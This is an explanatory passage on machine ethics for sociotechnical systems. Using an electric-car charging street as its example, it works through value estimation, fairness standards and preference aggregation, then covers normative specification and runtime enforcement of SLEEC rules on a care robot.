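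Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, faces a stricter form of this problem. Suppose an owner on the street always charges her car at six in the evening, when electricity is expensive. She may value having a full car early, or she may want to save money and keep forgetting the tariff. Her charging record fits both explanations, but only the first assumes she is rational. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are, so the engineer has to add an assumption about how people decide.

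### Combining choices with reasons

One such assumption, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is that people treat what they value as a reason when they decide, so their values should appear in the reasons they give. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) builds an estimation method on this idea and tries it on the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. The 1,376 participants had each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them also explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators had already labelled the resulting 3,229 explanations with values, and the researchers kept the five most frequent values.

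The simplest estimate uses only the points. A value's score is the sum of the points a person gave to the policies it is relevant to:

U(v) = Σₒ VO(v, o) · cₒ

Here cₒ is the number of points a participant gives policy *o*, and VO(v, o) is 1 if value *v* is relevant to that policy and 0 if not. At first, a value counts as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of all participants' explanations of that policy mentioned it. For example, a participant might give 10 points to the municipality taking the lead, 20 to residents doing it themselves, 30 to leaving it to the market, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places, none to storage and 20 to becoming a major energy supplier. The middle column shows the resulting scores.

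| Value | From points alone | After one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80, ranked first |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness gets all 100 points because it is relevant to all six policies. It would come first, or tie for first, for every participant, however they divided their points.

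Suppose she explains her 20 points for residents doing it themselves by saying only that neighbours should work together. This reason expresses cooperation, which her points had ranked below cost-effectiveness. The method gives priority to her words and stops counting cost-effectiveness towards that policy, which lowers the score for cost-effectiveness to 80. The two values are now tied, and cooperation ranks higher because she mentioned it. Another rule applies when someone gives different reasons for different policies, such as leadership for one and self-determination for another. Each value then stops counting towards the policy where they didn't mention it.

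To check the estimates, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values each person ranked higher. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as points alone. But they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both had judged, so their judgments are not a very reliable standard, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the combination, so most of the improvement came from reading what people wrote.

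The researchers also wanted software to read the explanations and to ask participants when it was unsure. They proposed starting with the people whose choices and words disagree most. To measure disagreement they used the Kemeny distance, which for rankings without ties adds 2 for every pair of values ranked in opposite order. With five values it runs from 0 to 20. In a simulation the software began with labelled explanations from a tenth of the available participants and received the correct labels for 39 more people in each round. Choosing those 39 by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. One likely reason is that the average distance was already 8, so large disagreements were common. The strategy also tended to pick people who had written too little for the software to learn much from.

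In a live consultation, a software agent could also respond to a mismatch by talking with the participant. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, who is taking part in a debate on Covid rules. Her estimated values differ sharply from everyone else's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the software may have misread her, or she may disagree with the group's ranking. Her agent could ask why she voted for a proposal, which is easier to answer than a question about freedom in general. She might change her mind while answering, and Liscio and colleagues regard such reflection as part of the process.

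### Ethical uncertainty

Autili and colleagues use the term "ethical uncertainty" for what better estimates would leave unsettled. They trace it to three sources: designers can see only part of what stakeholders expect, those expectations depend on circumstances, and people can interpret the same requirement differently. The third source distinguishes ethical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about requirements, which more information could reduce. Everyone near the drone might agree that it must respect residents' privacy but disagree about whether a blurred picture of a garden does so.

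Autili and colleagues set limits on this uncertainty using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics is what law and safety rules require, such as keeping out of closed airspace. Soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits. The drone can collect better data by flying more often, but this does some harm to privacy and wildlife. The acceptable balance may change with the season or when a village holds a festival under the drone's route.

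They conclude that designers should write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces people's preferences while it runs. An ordinary requirement might fix the drone's minimum height over houses, while a meta-requirement might specify how residents can object, how the drone detects that their objections conflict with the conservation agency's needs, and which aviation rules no objection can override. The design leaves what Autili and colleagues call "empty slots" for the preferences themselves.

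A fixed height is easier to test and to explain to a resident. A slot allows for people changing their minds, but whoever writes the meta-requirement still decides whose objections count. Autili and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not built such a drone.

### Negotiating over the whole system

Stakeholders whose values are known but conflict can bargain over the system's design. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose a value-based negotiation in which each offer specifies the whole system, including its norms. A stakeholder works out how the offer would serve their values, then accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer.

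They draw on interest-based negotiation, which separates what people demand from why they want it. On the street, one owner may demand a charging place at the start of the cheap period. If she only needs her car ready by seven, a rule that guarantees her an hour of charging before then meets her need and leaves the first hour free for a neighbour. Bargaining only over the first hour would miss that solution.

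Software can negotiate a price more easily than a specification. Price offers are numbers, each side knows which direction it prefers, and a concession is a step the other way. A specification has many parts, and privacy and safety have no common unit. Murukannaiah and colleagues therefore call for a systematic way to revise norms to produce sensible new offers, and a strategy for making concessions that doesn't require a ready-made utility function. Autili and colleagues add that the negotiation procedure is itself an ethical matter, since the result depends on who takes part, who represents the others and what each side must disclose.

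Little of this exists in working form. Liscio and colleagues cite one system, Nova (Aydoğan and colleagues, 2021), which negotiates norms based on values. In a 2026 review, Autili and colleagues found that automated negotiation still dealt mainly with prices and resources. Even work on privacy tended to treat permissions as something to trade for money.

### Absent people, false feedback and lost privacy

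All these methods reveal most about the people who supply the most data. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 500 of the 1,376 participants explained none of their choices, so a method that relies on explanations can use only their points, and residents who never opened the survey don't appear in the data. The Covid values came from ordinary residents, and *What Values should an Agent Align with?* warns that they may not fit healthcare providers. Autili and colleagues leave open how a negotiation can include affected people who don't take part and still be fast enough to use.

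People who do take part may lie. If the chargers learn from sanctions such as complaints, an owner on the street could complain about every charging session but her own until they favoured her. The damage depends partly on how the system combines people's values. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change the outcome under an egalitarian rule, which tries to keep the result close to the values of the person furthest from it. They call for incentives to report truthfully and for tests with varying numbers of dishonest participants.

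Learning people's values from their behavior also requires watching them. To know when Charlie prefers privacy, his agent has to record where he goes and whom he trusts, which he may want to keep private. Software can also estimate values without anyone's cooperation. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes models that detect Schwartz's values in Reddit posts and whether the writer is for or against them. It reports strong hostility to conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of monarchy, so an estimate of someone's values may also reveal their politics.

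Liscio and colleagues hold that stakeholders must consent to having their values inferred and must be able to challenge the result. Such consent is difficult to build into software. Charlie can switch off his agent, but the passers-by in his photographs cannot, and asking for their consent would require identifying them.

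## Choosing a standard of fairness for the whole system

Even if the engineer knows what the street's residents value, the cheap period still supplies only 42 kWh, and the four homes need 63. Before programming the limiter, the engineer has to choose a systemic ethical posture, which is the standard of fairness for the whole street. Several standards sound fair, but the choice among them changes which cars get the electricity.

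### Three ways to divide 42 kWh

The four homes, A, B, C and D, need 21, 21, 14 and 7 kWh respectively. Each home's welfare score is the share of its need that it receives, so a home that needs 21 kWh and gets 7 scores one third.

A utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the shares. One kWh is a seventh of what D needs but only a twenty-first of what A needs, so the rule fills D's car, then C's, and leaves 21 kWh for A and B. The shares add up to 3.0 however A and B split that remainder, so giving each of them half a charge scores the same as giving A a full charge and B nothing.

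Many people would instead start from equal amounts of 10.5 kWh per home. D has room for only 7 kWh, so the other three share the remaining 35 kWh and get about 11.7 kWh each.

Maximin makes the worst-off home as well off as possible. Here it gives every home two thirds of its need, which is 14 kWh each for A and B, 9.3 for C and 4.7 for D. The limiter can deliver this with its two places, provided C's car charges for the first 20 minutes and again for the last hour.

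The Gini index, which economists mostly use for incomes, puts a number on how unequal these divisions are:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the share that home *i* receives, *n* is the number of homes and x̄ is the average share. The index is 0 when all the shares are equal. With four homes, its maximum is 0.75, which it reaches when one home gets everything. If A and B get half their need while C and D get all of theirs, four of the six pairs of homes differ by 0.5. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 4. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 0.75 = 24, which makes G about 0.17.

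| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (A and B plug in first) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Greatest total, B left out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Greatest total, A and B at half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| Equal energy, capped at need | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.14 |
| Maximin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |

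A division can have a low Gini index and still be wasteful. Giving every home a third of its need would also score 0, but half the electricity would go unused. Minimising disparity, the sense of egalitarianism introduced earlier, has the same weakness. Suppose A's car has to leave after 90 minutes, so it can get at most half its charge. Maximin lets the other homes rise to three quarters each, because this takes nothing from A. Minimising disparity would hold them all at half and waste 10.5 kWh. Much of the computing literature calls both rules "egalitarian", so readers have to check which rule a paper uses.

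### Share of need or kilowatt-hours

Each rule also depends on how welfare is defined. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), an early version of a survey of ethical principles in computing, found that every principle needs a definition of welfare before anyone can program it. Possible definitions include pleasure, satisfied preferences, income and assets, and the ability to do certain things.

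The results change if the engineer counts kilowatt-hours instead of shares. Every division that uses the whole supply now totals 42 kilowatt-hours, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally, including first come, first served. Maximin now leads to equal energy, meeting the smallest user's demand in full and then raising the other three together. The Gini ranking reverses, so equal energy (0.08) now counts as more equal than two thirds each (0.19).

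The rules also rely on different assumptions about how to compare people. Adding up shares treats a tenth of one household's need as equal to a tenth of another's, no matter how much each already has. Maximin requires only a judgement about who is worst off, but it allows any loss to other households if the worst-off household gains. For example, it ranks two thirds for everyone above the half-charge division, although A and B would each gain a sixth of their need and C and D would each lose a third. The Gini index requires a scale with a true zero, because its formula divides by the average.

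Both units may fail to measure what the owners care about. If they need their cars for particular journeys, a battery charged to two thirds could be useless. Maximin fully charges no car, while the division that leaves B out fully charges three. Since the cars on the street charge every night, A and B could take turns being left out.

One way to reduce the dependence on units is to multiply the homes' shares instead of adding them, a method called the Nash product. Switching from shares to kilowatt-hours multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same division still has the highest product. On the street, that division gives each home equal energy, capped at its need. Leaving any home with nothing makes the product zero. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared the product with the sum by asking people to pick the best compromise. When both methods recommended the same option,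 participants largely chose it. This doesn't settle which method to use on the street, where the two disagree.

Owners also report their own needs, and some rules reward lying. Under the two-thirds rule, D's owner could claim to need 21 kWh instead of 7. The claims would then total 77 kWh, and the rule would allot D about 11.5 kWh, so D's car would get the full 7 kWh it needs instead of the 4.7 kWh an honest claim would bring. Under the utilitarian rule, owners gain by understating their needs, because small users come first. With equal energy capped at need, nobody gains by lying.

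### The total against the worst-off

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up welfare. He showed that if the standard axioms of rational choice under risk hold, a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' welfare. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the engineer still has to decide how much each home counts.

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone equally likely to own any of the four homes would get, on average, 75 per cent of what they need under the utilitarian rule and 67 per cent under maximin. But the utilitarian rule may also give them a one in four chance of an empty battery, and Rawls thought people would guard against the worst outcome. His reasoning is more persuasive when the worst outcome is severe. An owner who misses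 a cheap charge can buy electricity later at full price, but a patient who misses treatment may not get another chance.

An engineer can also choose something in between. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025), which builds on Harsanyi's result, uses a parameter ρ for this purpose. At ρ = 1 everyone counts equally, and as ρ approaches 0 only the worst-off person counts. A simple version for the street sorts the shares from lowest to highest and maximises

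W = s₁ + ρs₂ + ρ²s₃ + ρ³s₄

When ρ is between about 0.77 and 1, the best division gives A and B half their need and fills C's and D's cars. Between about 0.63 and 0.77, it fills D's car and gives each of the other homes five eighths of its need. Below about 0.63, every home gets two thirds. A tiny drop in ρ near 0.77 can reduce C's charge by more than a third, so the parameter makes the choice adjustable but no easier to justify.

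Simulation can show what a standard does over time. *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences* (Woodgate, 2023) reports preliminary results for a shared heating system in which agents stated their preferences at each step and a central module decided. Maximin gave the best payoffs, and egalitarianism distributed resources most evenly. The utilitarian rule has the highest total in a single decision by definition, but over many steps one decision may change the conditions for the next.

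### Principles in software

Researchers have tested some of these standards in software much more than others. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024), in *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, the published version of the survey, identified 21 principles in the computing literature and recorded how each paper evaluated its work. A "test" compares a system's results with some standard of correctness, and a "proof" shows that the system behaves as specified. Counting the papers they list under five of the main principles gives this picture:

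| Principle | On the street | Papers with tests | Papers with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Greatest total share | 14 | 7 |
| Maximin | Two thirds of need each | 4 | 4 |
| Egalitarianism | Smallest differences between homes | 1 | 4 |
| Envy-freeness | No owner would rather have a neighbour's supply | 0 | 1 |
| Proportionalism | Energy in proportion to contribution, such as money paid towards the transformer | 0 | 1 |

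Utilitarianism may be the most common standard partly because a sum is easy to program, and its popularity is not evidence that it is fairer. Equal energy is the only envy-free division in the earlier table. Under maximin, for example, C's owner would rather have A's 14 kWh. The survey lists no test of envy-freeness, and it found few papers on agents that reach a collective decision without a central mechanism.

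Some principles require information that a charger doesn't have. Luck egalitarianism accepts inequalities that come from people's own choices but not those that come from bad luck. If A's owner drives long distances to visit patients and B's owner does so for pleasure, the principle might treat their identical needs differently. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that it is hard to define what lies within a person's control. Judging this would also require collecting more of the private data that residents may want to withhold.

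### Combining rankings of values

Besides dividing the electricity, the engineer has to combine the residents' differing values into something the whole system can act on. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, treat this as a search for the consensus with the smallest distance from everyone's views:

U_p = [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|ᵖ]^(1/p)

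Here Rᵢ[j] is the position person *i* gives to value *j*, R_S[j] is that value's position in the consensus, and wᵢ is the person's weight. The parameter *p* sets the ethical principle. At *p* = 1 the method minimises total disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more, and at *p* = ∞ only the largest counts, which they call egalitarian.

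Suppose the residents rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly the limiter should favour a reliable household supply over fully charged cars. The four owners answer 1, 2, 2 and 3. The lodger, who has no car, answers 9.

| *p* | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| ∞ | 5 | 16 | 4 |

At *p* = 1 the consensus is the middle answer, and it would still be 2 if the lodger had said 4. At *p* = 2 it is the average, or the weighted average if people have different weights. At *p* = ∞ it is halfway between the two most extreme answers, so the lodger could raise the consensus to 5.5 by saying 10. Weights have no effect at *p* = ∞, so giving the lodger half a vote would make no difference.

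"Utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are loose labels here, because the distance between a consensus and someone's stated opinion is not the same as that person's welfare. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) interprets the distance more cautiously as the effort of compromise, meaning how far each member of a group must move from their own priorities for the group to agree on its top option. Minimising the total movement can put most of the burden on a few members, while minimising the largest movement spreads it more evenly.

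Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation and to a survey of values in 34 European countries. They first combined people's views on which values each option serves, and then people's preferences among those values. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, later measured how well the results fitted 876 of the consultation's participants. People's distances from the utilitarian consensus varied most, and some people were very far from it. Distances from the egalitarian consensus varied little, but most people were further from it than from the group agreements that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose instead.

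In their method, each person sets a limit on how far their views may move. Software links people whose views are within each other's limits and gradually shifts those views closer together, until people form groups with one agreement each. Medium limits divided the participants into eight groups. One group ranked becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranked it last. Tight limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member. Grouping people inevitably makes the agreements fit their views somewhat better, since people are usually closer to the average of a like-minded group than to the average of everyone. Several agreements could help a municipality that can adopt different policies in different districts. The street has only one transformer, so its residents would still need a common rule.

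### Letting people choose the principle

Someone has to choose *p*, and with Lera-Leri and colleagues' method that is the decision-maker who runs it. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, let the people concerned choose it instead. Their method works in three steps:

1. Each person states how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism. For example, Alice might put egalitarianism at 0.9 and utilitarianism at 0.1.
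2. The software combines these preferences with the distance formula, using *p* = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result barely changes. It averages the results and selects the *p* whose result is closest to the average.
3. It uses that *p* to combine people's values and their judgements of the proposed actions.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tried this on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating each country as one agent. They used two values, tradition and hedonism, and one proposal, an EU-wide benefit scheme. They counted agreement that a fair society needs small differences in living standards as support for egalitarianism. The method selected *p* = 2.5. Each country then ranked five consensuses by how close they were to its own values. The *p* = 2.5 consensus scored 76 points. The next best scored 70 and used *p* = 2.2, the point at which the consensus switches from being closer to the utilitarian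 extreme to being closer to the egalitarian one.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri's measurements don't support their further conclusion that their method is fairer than the alternatives. The median distance between a country's values and the consensus was 0.114 with their method, 0.062 with *p* = 2.2, and 0.076 with a method that uses several values of *p* at once. *p* = 2.2 also won seven of eight further tests with invented preferences about principles. Trevorrow and Ajmeri's method won only when people's principles closely matched their values. The choice of method also had little practical effect in the real data. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for the benefit scheme ranged from −0.02 to 0 across all five methods.

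Asking people for their principles creates a regress, because the software then needs another principle to combine their answers. Averaging over many values of *p* reduces this problem, but Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that some bias remains. People may also answer strategically. Someone with a minority view could claim to be an egalitarian, because a high *p* pulls the consensus towards outliers. The experiment assumed that nobody does this.

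### Whether combining opinions avoids the moral choice

The regress is one case of a broader objection. Developers often combine people's opinions to avoid imposing their own moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choice to where it is harder to see. Someone still decides who counts, how to represent and weigh their views, and which procedure combines them.

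The street example shows how much can depend on whose ratings are counted. If the engineer asks only the car owners, leaving out the lodger, their ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give a consensus of 2 at *p* = 1, *p* = 2 and *p* = ∞, so utilitarians and egalitarians no longer disagree. If the residents voted on a rule of division, someone would still have to decide whether the lodger had a vote.

The procedure for combining moral judgements also matters, because two programs given the same judgements can permit different options. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a program that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing the post gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing history. Leaving it up gets a minus for the child's dignity and pluses for public access and historical memory. A program that permits any option with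 at least two pluses would allow only leaving the post up, while one that rejects any option with a minus would allow neither.

No procedure is neutral enough to avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy three modest conditions. The group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, its ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what people think of a third, and no single person should dictate the result. A designer has to give up at least one of these conditions, and deciding which one is partly a moral question.

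Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions behind combining opinions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision, but they don't conclude that developers should stop combining opinions. This openness is also the best defence of Lera-Leri and colleagues' method, because a designer who has to write down *p* and the weights gives critics something specific to dispute, and anyone can rerun the calculation with other settings. The disagreement about principles mattered very little for the benefit scheme, but on the street, changing *p* moves the consensus from 2 to 5, so the engineer has to defend the setting to the residents.

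This defence works only for questions that a group is entitled to settle. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some decisions belong to individuals, whatever the group's combined preferences. Trevorrow and Ajmeri likewise suggest keeping non-negotiable matters, such as acts that the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, out of the calculation. The residents can reasonably combine their views on how to share 42 kWh, but no value of *p* would justify publishing the hours when D's owner is away from home.

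## Writing norms and enforcing them in the control loop

Suppose the residents choose maximin, so that every home gets two thirds of the electricity it needs. That decision has no effect until someone turns it into instructions for software and obligations for people. Engineers can write norms, which a party can break but must then answer for, or rules that software enforces on a machine as it runs.

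### Norms as relations between parties

Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019), in *Desen*, write every norm as a relation between two parties:

n(subject, object, condition, consequence)

The letter *n* stands for the type of norm. A commitment (c) requires the subject to bring about the consequence once the condition holds. A prohibition (p) forbids the subject to bring it about, and an authorisation (a) allows it. Here are three norms for the street, assuming that A's owner is the district nurse.

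| Norm | Broken when | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|
| c(company, owner D, need declared by 9 pm, car has two thirds of its need by 7 am) | D's owner declares in time and the car gets less | The electricity company to D's owner |
| p(owner D, company, always, need overstated) | D's owner claims 21 kWh for a car that needs 7 | D's owner to the company |
| a(owner A, company, called to a patient, charging out of turn) | A patient calls and the limiter still refuses her | The company to A's owner |

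When two cars were left uncharged earlier, everyone had a valid defence because nobody had promised anything. Under the first norm, D's owner can call the company to account, and the company can't reply that the transformer stayed within its limit. The commitment only comes into force if D's owner declares a need by nine. Otherwise it expires, and the company owes nothing that night.

The third norm, authorisation, reverses the direction of accountability, because Kafalı and colleagues require whoever grants it to make sure that nothing blocks its holder. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh instead says that the holder breaches an authorisation by acting when its condition doesn't hold, for instance if the nurse jumps the queue when no patient has called. Kafalı and colleagues' definition protects the nurse but, unlike Singh's, not her neighbours, so an engineer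 who uses it needs a separate prohibition on jumping the queue without a call.

Singh developed his version for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a 30-year, $400 million project in which research institutions share underwater vehicles, sensors and data. In his version, each norm arises within an organisation, which can hear complaints. He also adds two types of norm. One is the sanction, such as ejecting a member who publishes shared data elsewhere. The other is the power, the ability to change other people's norms, usually just by declaring the change. For example, an administrator has the power to admit members by creating accounts, but she is prohibited from doing so without the membership department's approval. If she does it anyway, the new member is still admitted, although the organisation may later revoke the account and sanction her. On the street, the nurse would have a power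 if the limiter gave her a place whenever she declared a call. A false declaration would still get her the place, but she would have to answer for it afterwards.

One norm can also refer to the breach of another. For example, the company might commit to paying for D's daytime charging if it breaks its first commitment.

### Repairing conflicts with technical controls

The limiter is a technical control, which Kafalı and colleagues call a mechanism. Mechanisms "regiment" behaviour by making the alternatives impossible, so they can conflict with norms that permit those alternatives. If a patient calls at one in the morning while two neighbours are charging, the third norm entitles the nurse to a place, but the limiter prevents her from taking it.

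An engineer can find this conflict before building anything. The traditional test of a design is whether the assumptions about its surroundings and the mechanisms together guarantee the requirements. Kafalı and colleagues add norms to the test:

assumptions, mechanisms, norms ⊢ requirements

The symbol ⊢ means "guarantee". Software explores the possible courses of events and reports any that break a requirement. The engineer then repairs the design and tests it again, because a repair may cause a new failure. On the street this might take three rounds:

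1. The engineer changes the limiter's condition from "a place is free" to "a place is free or the nurse has a call". Three chargers can now run at once and draw 21 kW, which overloads the transformer.
2. The limiter pauses a neighbour's charger whenever the nurse jumps the queue. The load stays at 14 kW, but maximin already uses all 42 kWh, so an extra hour for the nurse takes 7 kWh from her neighbours. The company breaks its commitment to at least one of them.
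3. The engineer lets the paused car finish charging after the cheap period, at the company's expense. All the requirements now hold.

Kafalı and colleagues collected such repairs into a set of patterns and tried them on a hospital in a national emergency. The initial design prohibited doctors from sharing a patient's health information with anyone without consent. In an emergency, patients can't give consent and US privacy rules let doctors inform the family, so the design failed a requirement. The first repair relaxed the prohibition on sharing with relatives and outside doctors in emergencies. Outside doctors could then pass the information on, so the second repair prohibited them from doing so.

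Their alternative replaces the original prohibition with software that stops doctors from copying records. They assume that a mechanism costs more than a norm but is less likely to fail. But as written, the block applies whenever consent is missing, so it would seem to stop a doctor from informing the family in an emergency, the case that prompted the repair.

Other patterns move a requirement from software to people or from people to software. A computer that logs doctors out after 15 idle minutes protects records, but it also leads staff to share passwords or write them down. The "normify" pattern extends the limit to two hours and adds a commitment to log out before leaving the computer. If doctors forget to clear the stored data on a shared computer, the "mechanize" pattern adds a program that clears it for them and a prohibition on removing the program.

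*Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016) runs the test in two ways to find out where people's honesty matters most. The first assumes that everyone keeps the norms, which shows whether the norms would be sufficient. The second allows breaches, which shows which requirements then fail. On the street, the second test would show that fair shares depend on honest declarations. The engineer could respond by having the chargers read each car's battery level and prohibiting owners from tampering with the reading.

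The evidence for mixing norms and mechanisms comes from *Desen*, in which Kafalı and colleagues simulated a community of 100 residents and one hospital under eight combinations of illness, staffing and reliability. An average of 57 residents survived with norms alone. Only 34 survived with mechanisms alone, because a failed mechanism could delay treatment for critically ill patients. A mixed design, in which software stopped doctors from publishing records online and norms covered the rest, kept 59 alive. These differences were not statistically significant in pairwise comparisons, and they depend on the assumption that mechanisms are out of action 10 to 30 per cent of the time. The mixed design did significantly reduce unauthorised disclosures, from an average of 0.97 with norms alone to 0.19.

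The patterns themselves made less difference. In an experiment with 32 graduate students, those who had the patterns wrote specifications that covered 65 per cent of the norms in a model answer, compared with 62 per cent for those without them. The gap was not significant. Only students new to norms and modelling clearly benefited.

### SLEEC rules

Norms describe what people and organisations owe each other, but a robot in someone's bedroom also needs to know what to do next. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose SLEEC rules for this purpose. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home, and their method has five stages:

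1. List the principles that matter in this setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Choose something concrete to stand for each principle, such as consent or following instructions for autonomy, and connect it to what the robot can do. This produces simple rules, for instance that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong. If the user is undressed, open curtains would expose them.
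4. Decide which principle matters more in that situation, here autonomy or privacy.
5. Add an "unless" clause to the rule and take the new version back to stage 3, until nobody raises another concern.

The finished rule might be that the robot opens the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them shut and explains why.

Many rules need several "unless" clauses, and their order matters. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use this form, where each C is a condition and each O an obligation:

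if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂

Each clause is an exception to the one before it. The last clause takes priority, but only if all the earlier conditions also hold. If C₀ and C₂ are true and C₁ is false, the robot must do O₀, and the last clause has no effect.

### Putting the rules into a robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a system that applies such rules while a robot is working. Their robot guides diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre through exercises and meals. They turned principles into robot behaviour in four steps.

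The researchers drafted rules using Townsend and colleagues' method, then revised them into a final set of nine after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. None of the interviewees was a patient or a nurse, so the set lacks much of the consultation that, according to Townsend and colleagues, makes a rule legitimate.

A compiler translates the rules into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that checks conditions and updates values one step at a time. Software then looks for rules that can never apply and for contradictory orders, such as opening and closing a door at the same time.

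The enforcer is a MAPE-K loop that the researchers wrapped around the robot. The monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "too warm" for 26 °C or more. The formal model handles analysis and planning by working out which obligations apply. The executor turns each obligation into tasks, which the robot's own software carries out before anything it had already planned.

**Operation.** The enforcer runs alongside the robot and keeps logs. Engineers can upload revised rules without stopping it.

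The enforcer considers only the facts that matter to the rules. It doesn't choose the robot's goals or plan its route. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the possible combinations of these facts into three regions. In the *ethics-respectful* region, no rule applies. In the *ethics-critical* region, at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the respectful region by doing what the rule requires. In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it can't return to the respectful region.

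The critical region includes routine work. The robot enters it every lunchtime, because one of the nine rules obliges it to deliver a meal when the patient is ready.

### Rule S2 in one training session

Rule S2 covers pauses in a training session. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. It has three "unless" clauses:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
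- If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to go on.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. The robot's camera has counted them, and the monitor reports that she isn't exercising and has done too few. The first exception applies, so the robot encourages her. She stays in her chair. The monitor also reports that the robot has encouraged her, so the second exception applies, and the screen offers her a rest, a drink of water or the option to end the session. When she reports a sore knee, all four conditions hold and the robot calls the nurse.

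The result is different if the robot knows about the knee from the start.

| Not exercising | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Encourage her |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask how she wants to go on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Encourage her |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Show the next exercise after one minute |

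In the last two rows, the robot urges a patient with a sore knee to continue or shows her another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt sessions over a passing lack of motivation, and they say its ordinary programming should handle severe problems. But a problem can be worth a nurse's attention without being severe. A separate rule for pain would be safer, as long as S2 didn't apply at the same time.

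### What the tests measured

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations with random conditions and worked out in advance what the nine rules required in each. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in all 750. The robot received its orders an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds after in the slowest case.

The tests ran on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, connected to a more powerful computer that enforced the rules. A program supplied the conditions and recorded the responses, so nobody exercised in front of a camera. The perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the rules as written. It doesn't measure how often a camera would miscount repetitions or whether the rules are good. If the rules called for giving a patient with a sore knee the next exercise, doing so would count as a success.

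The researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses and found that doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the time needed to evaluate the model. This growth matters little at present sizes, because sets as large as the biggest published one they found, with 39 rules, took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

They also installed the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, and ran rule S2. ARI showed exercises and asked for the user's wishes, as the rule required. This prototype couldn't yet handle time limits, such as the one-minute wait. The other eight rules have not been tried on a robot of this kind.

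### Enforcement or accountability

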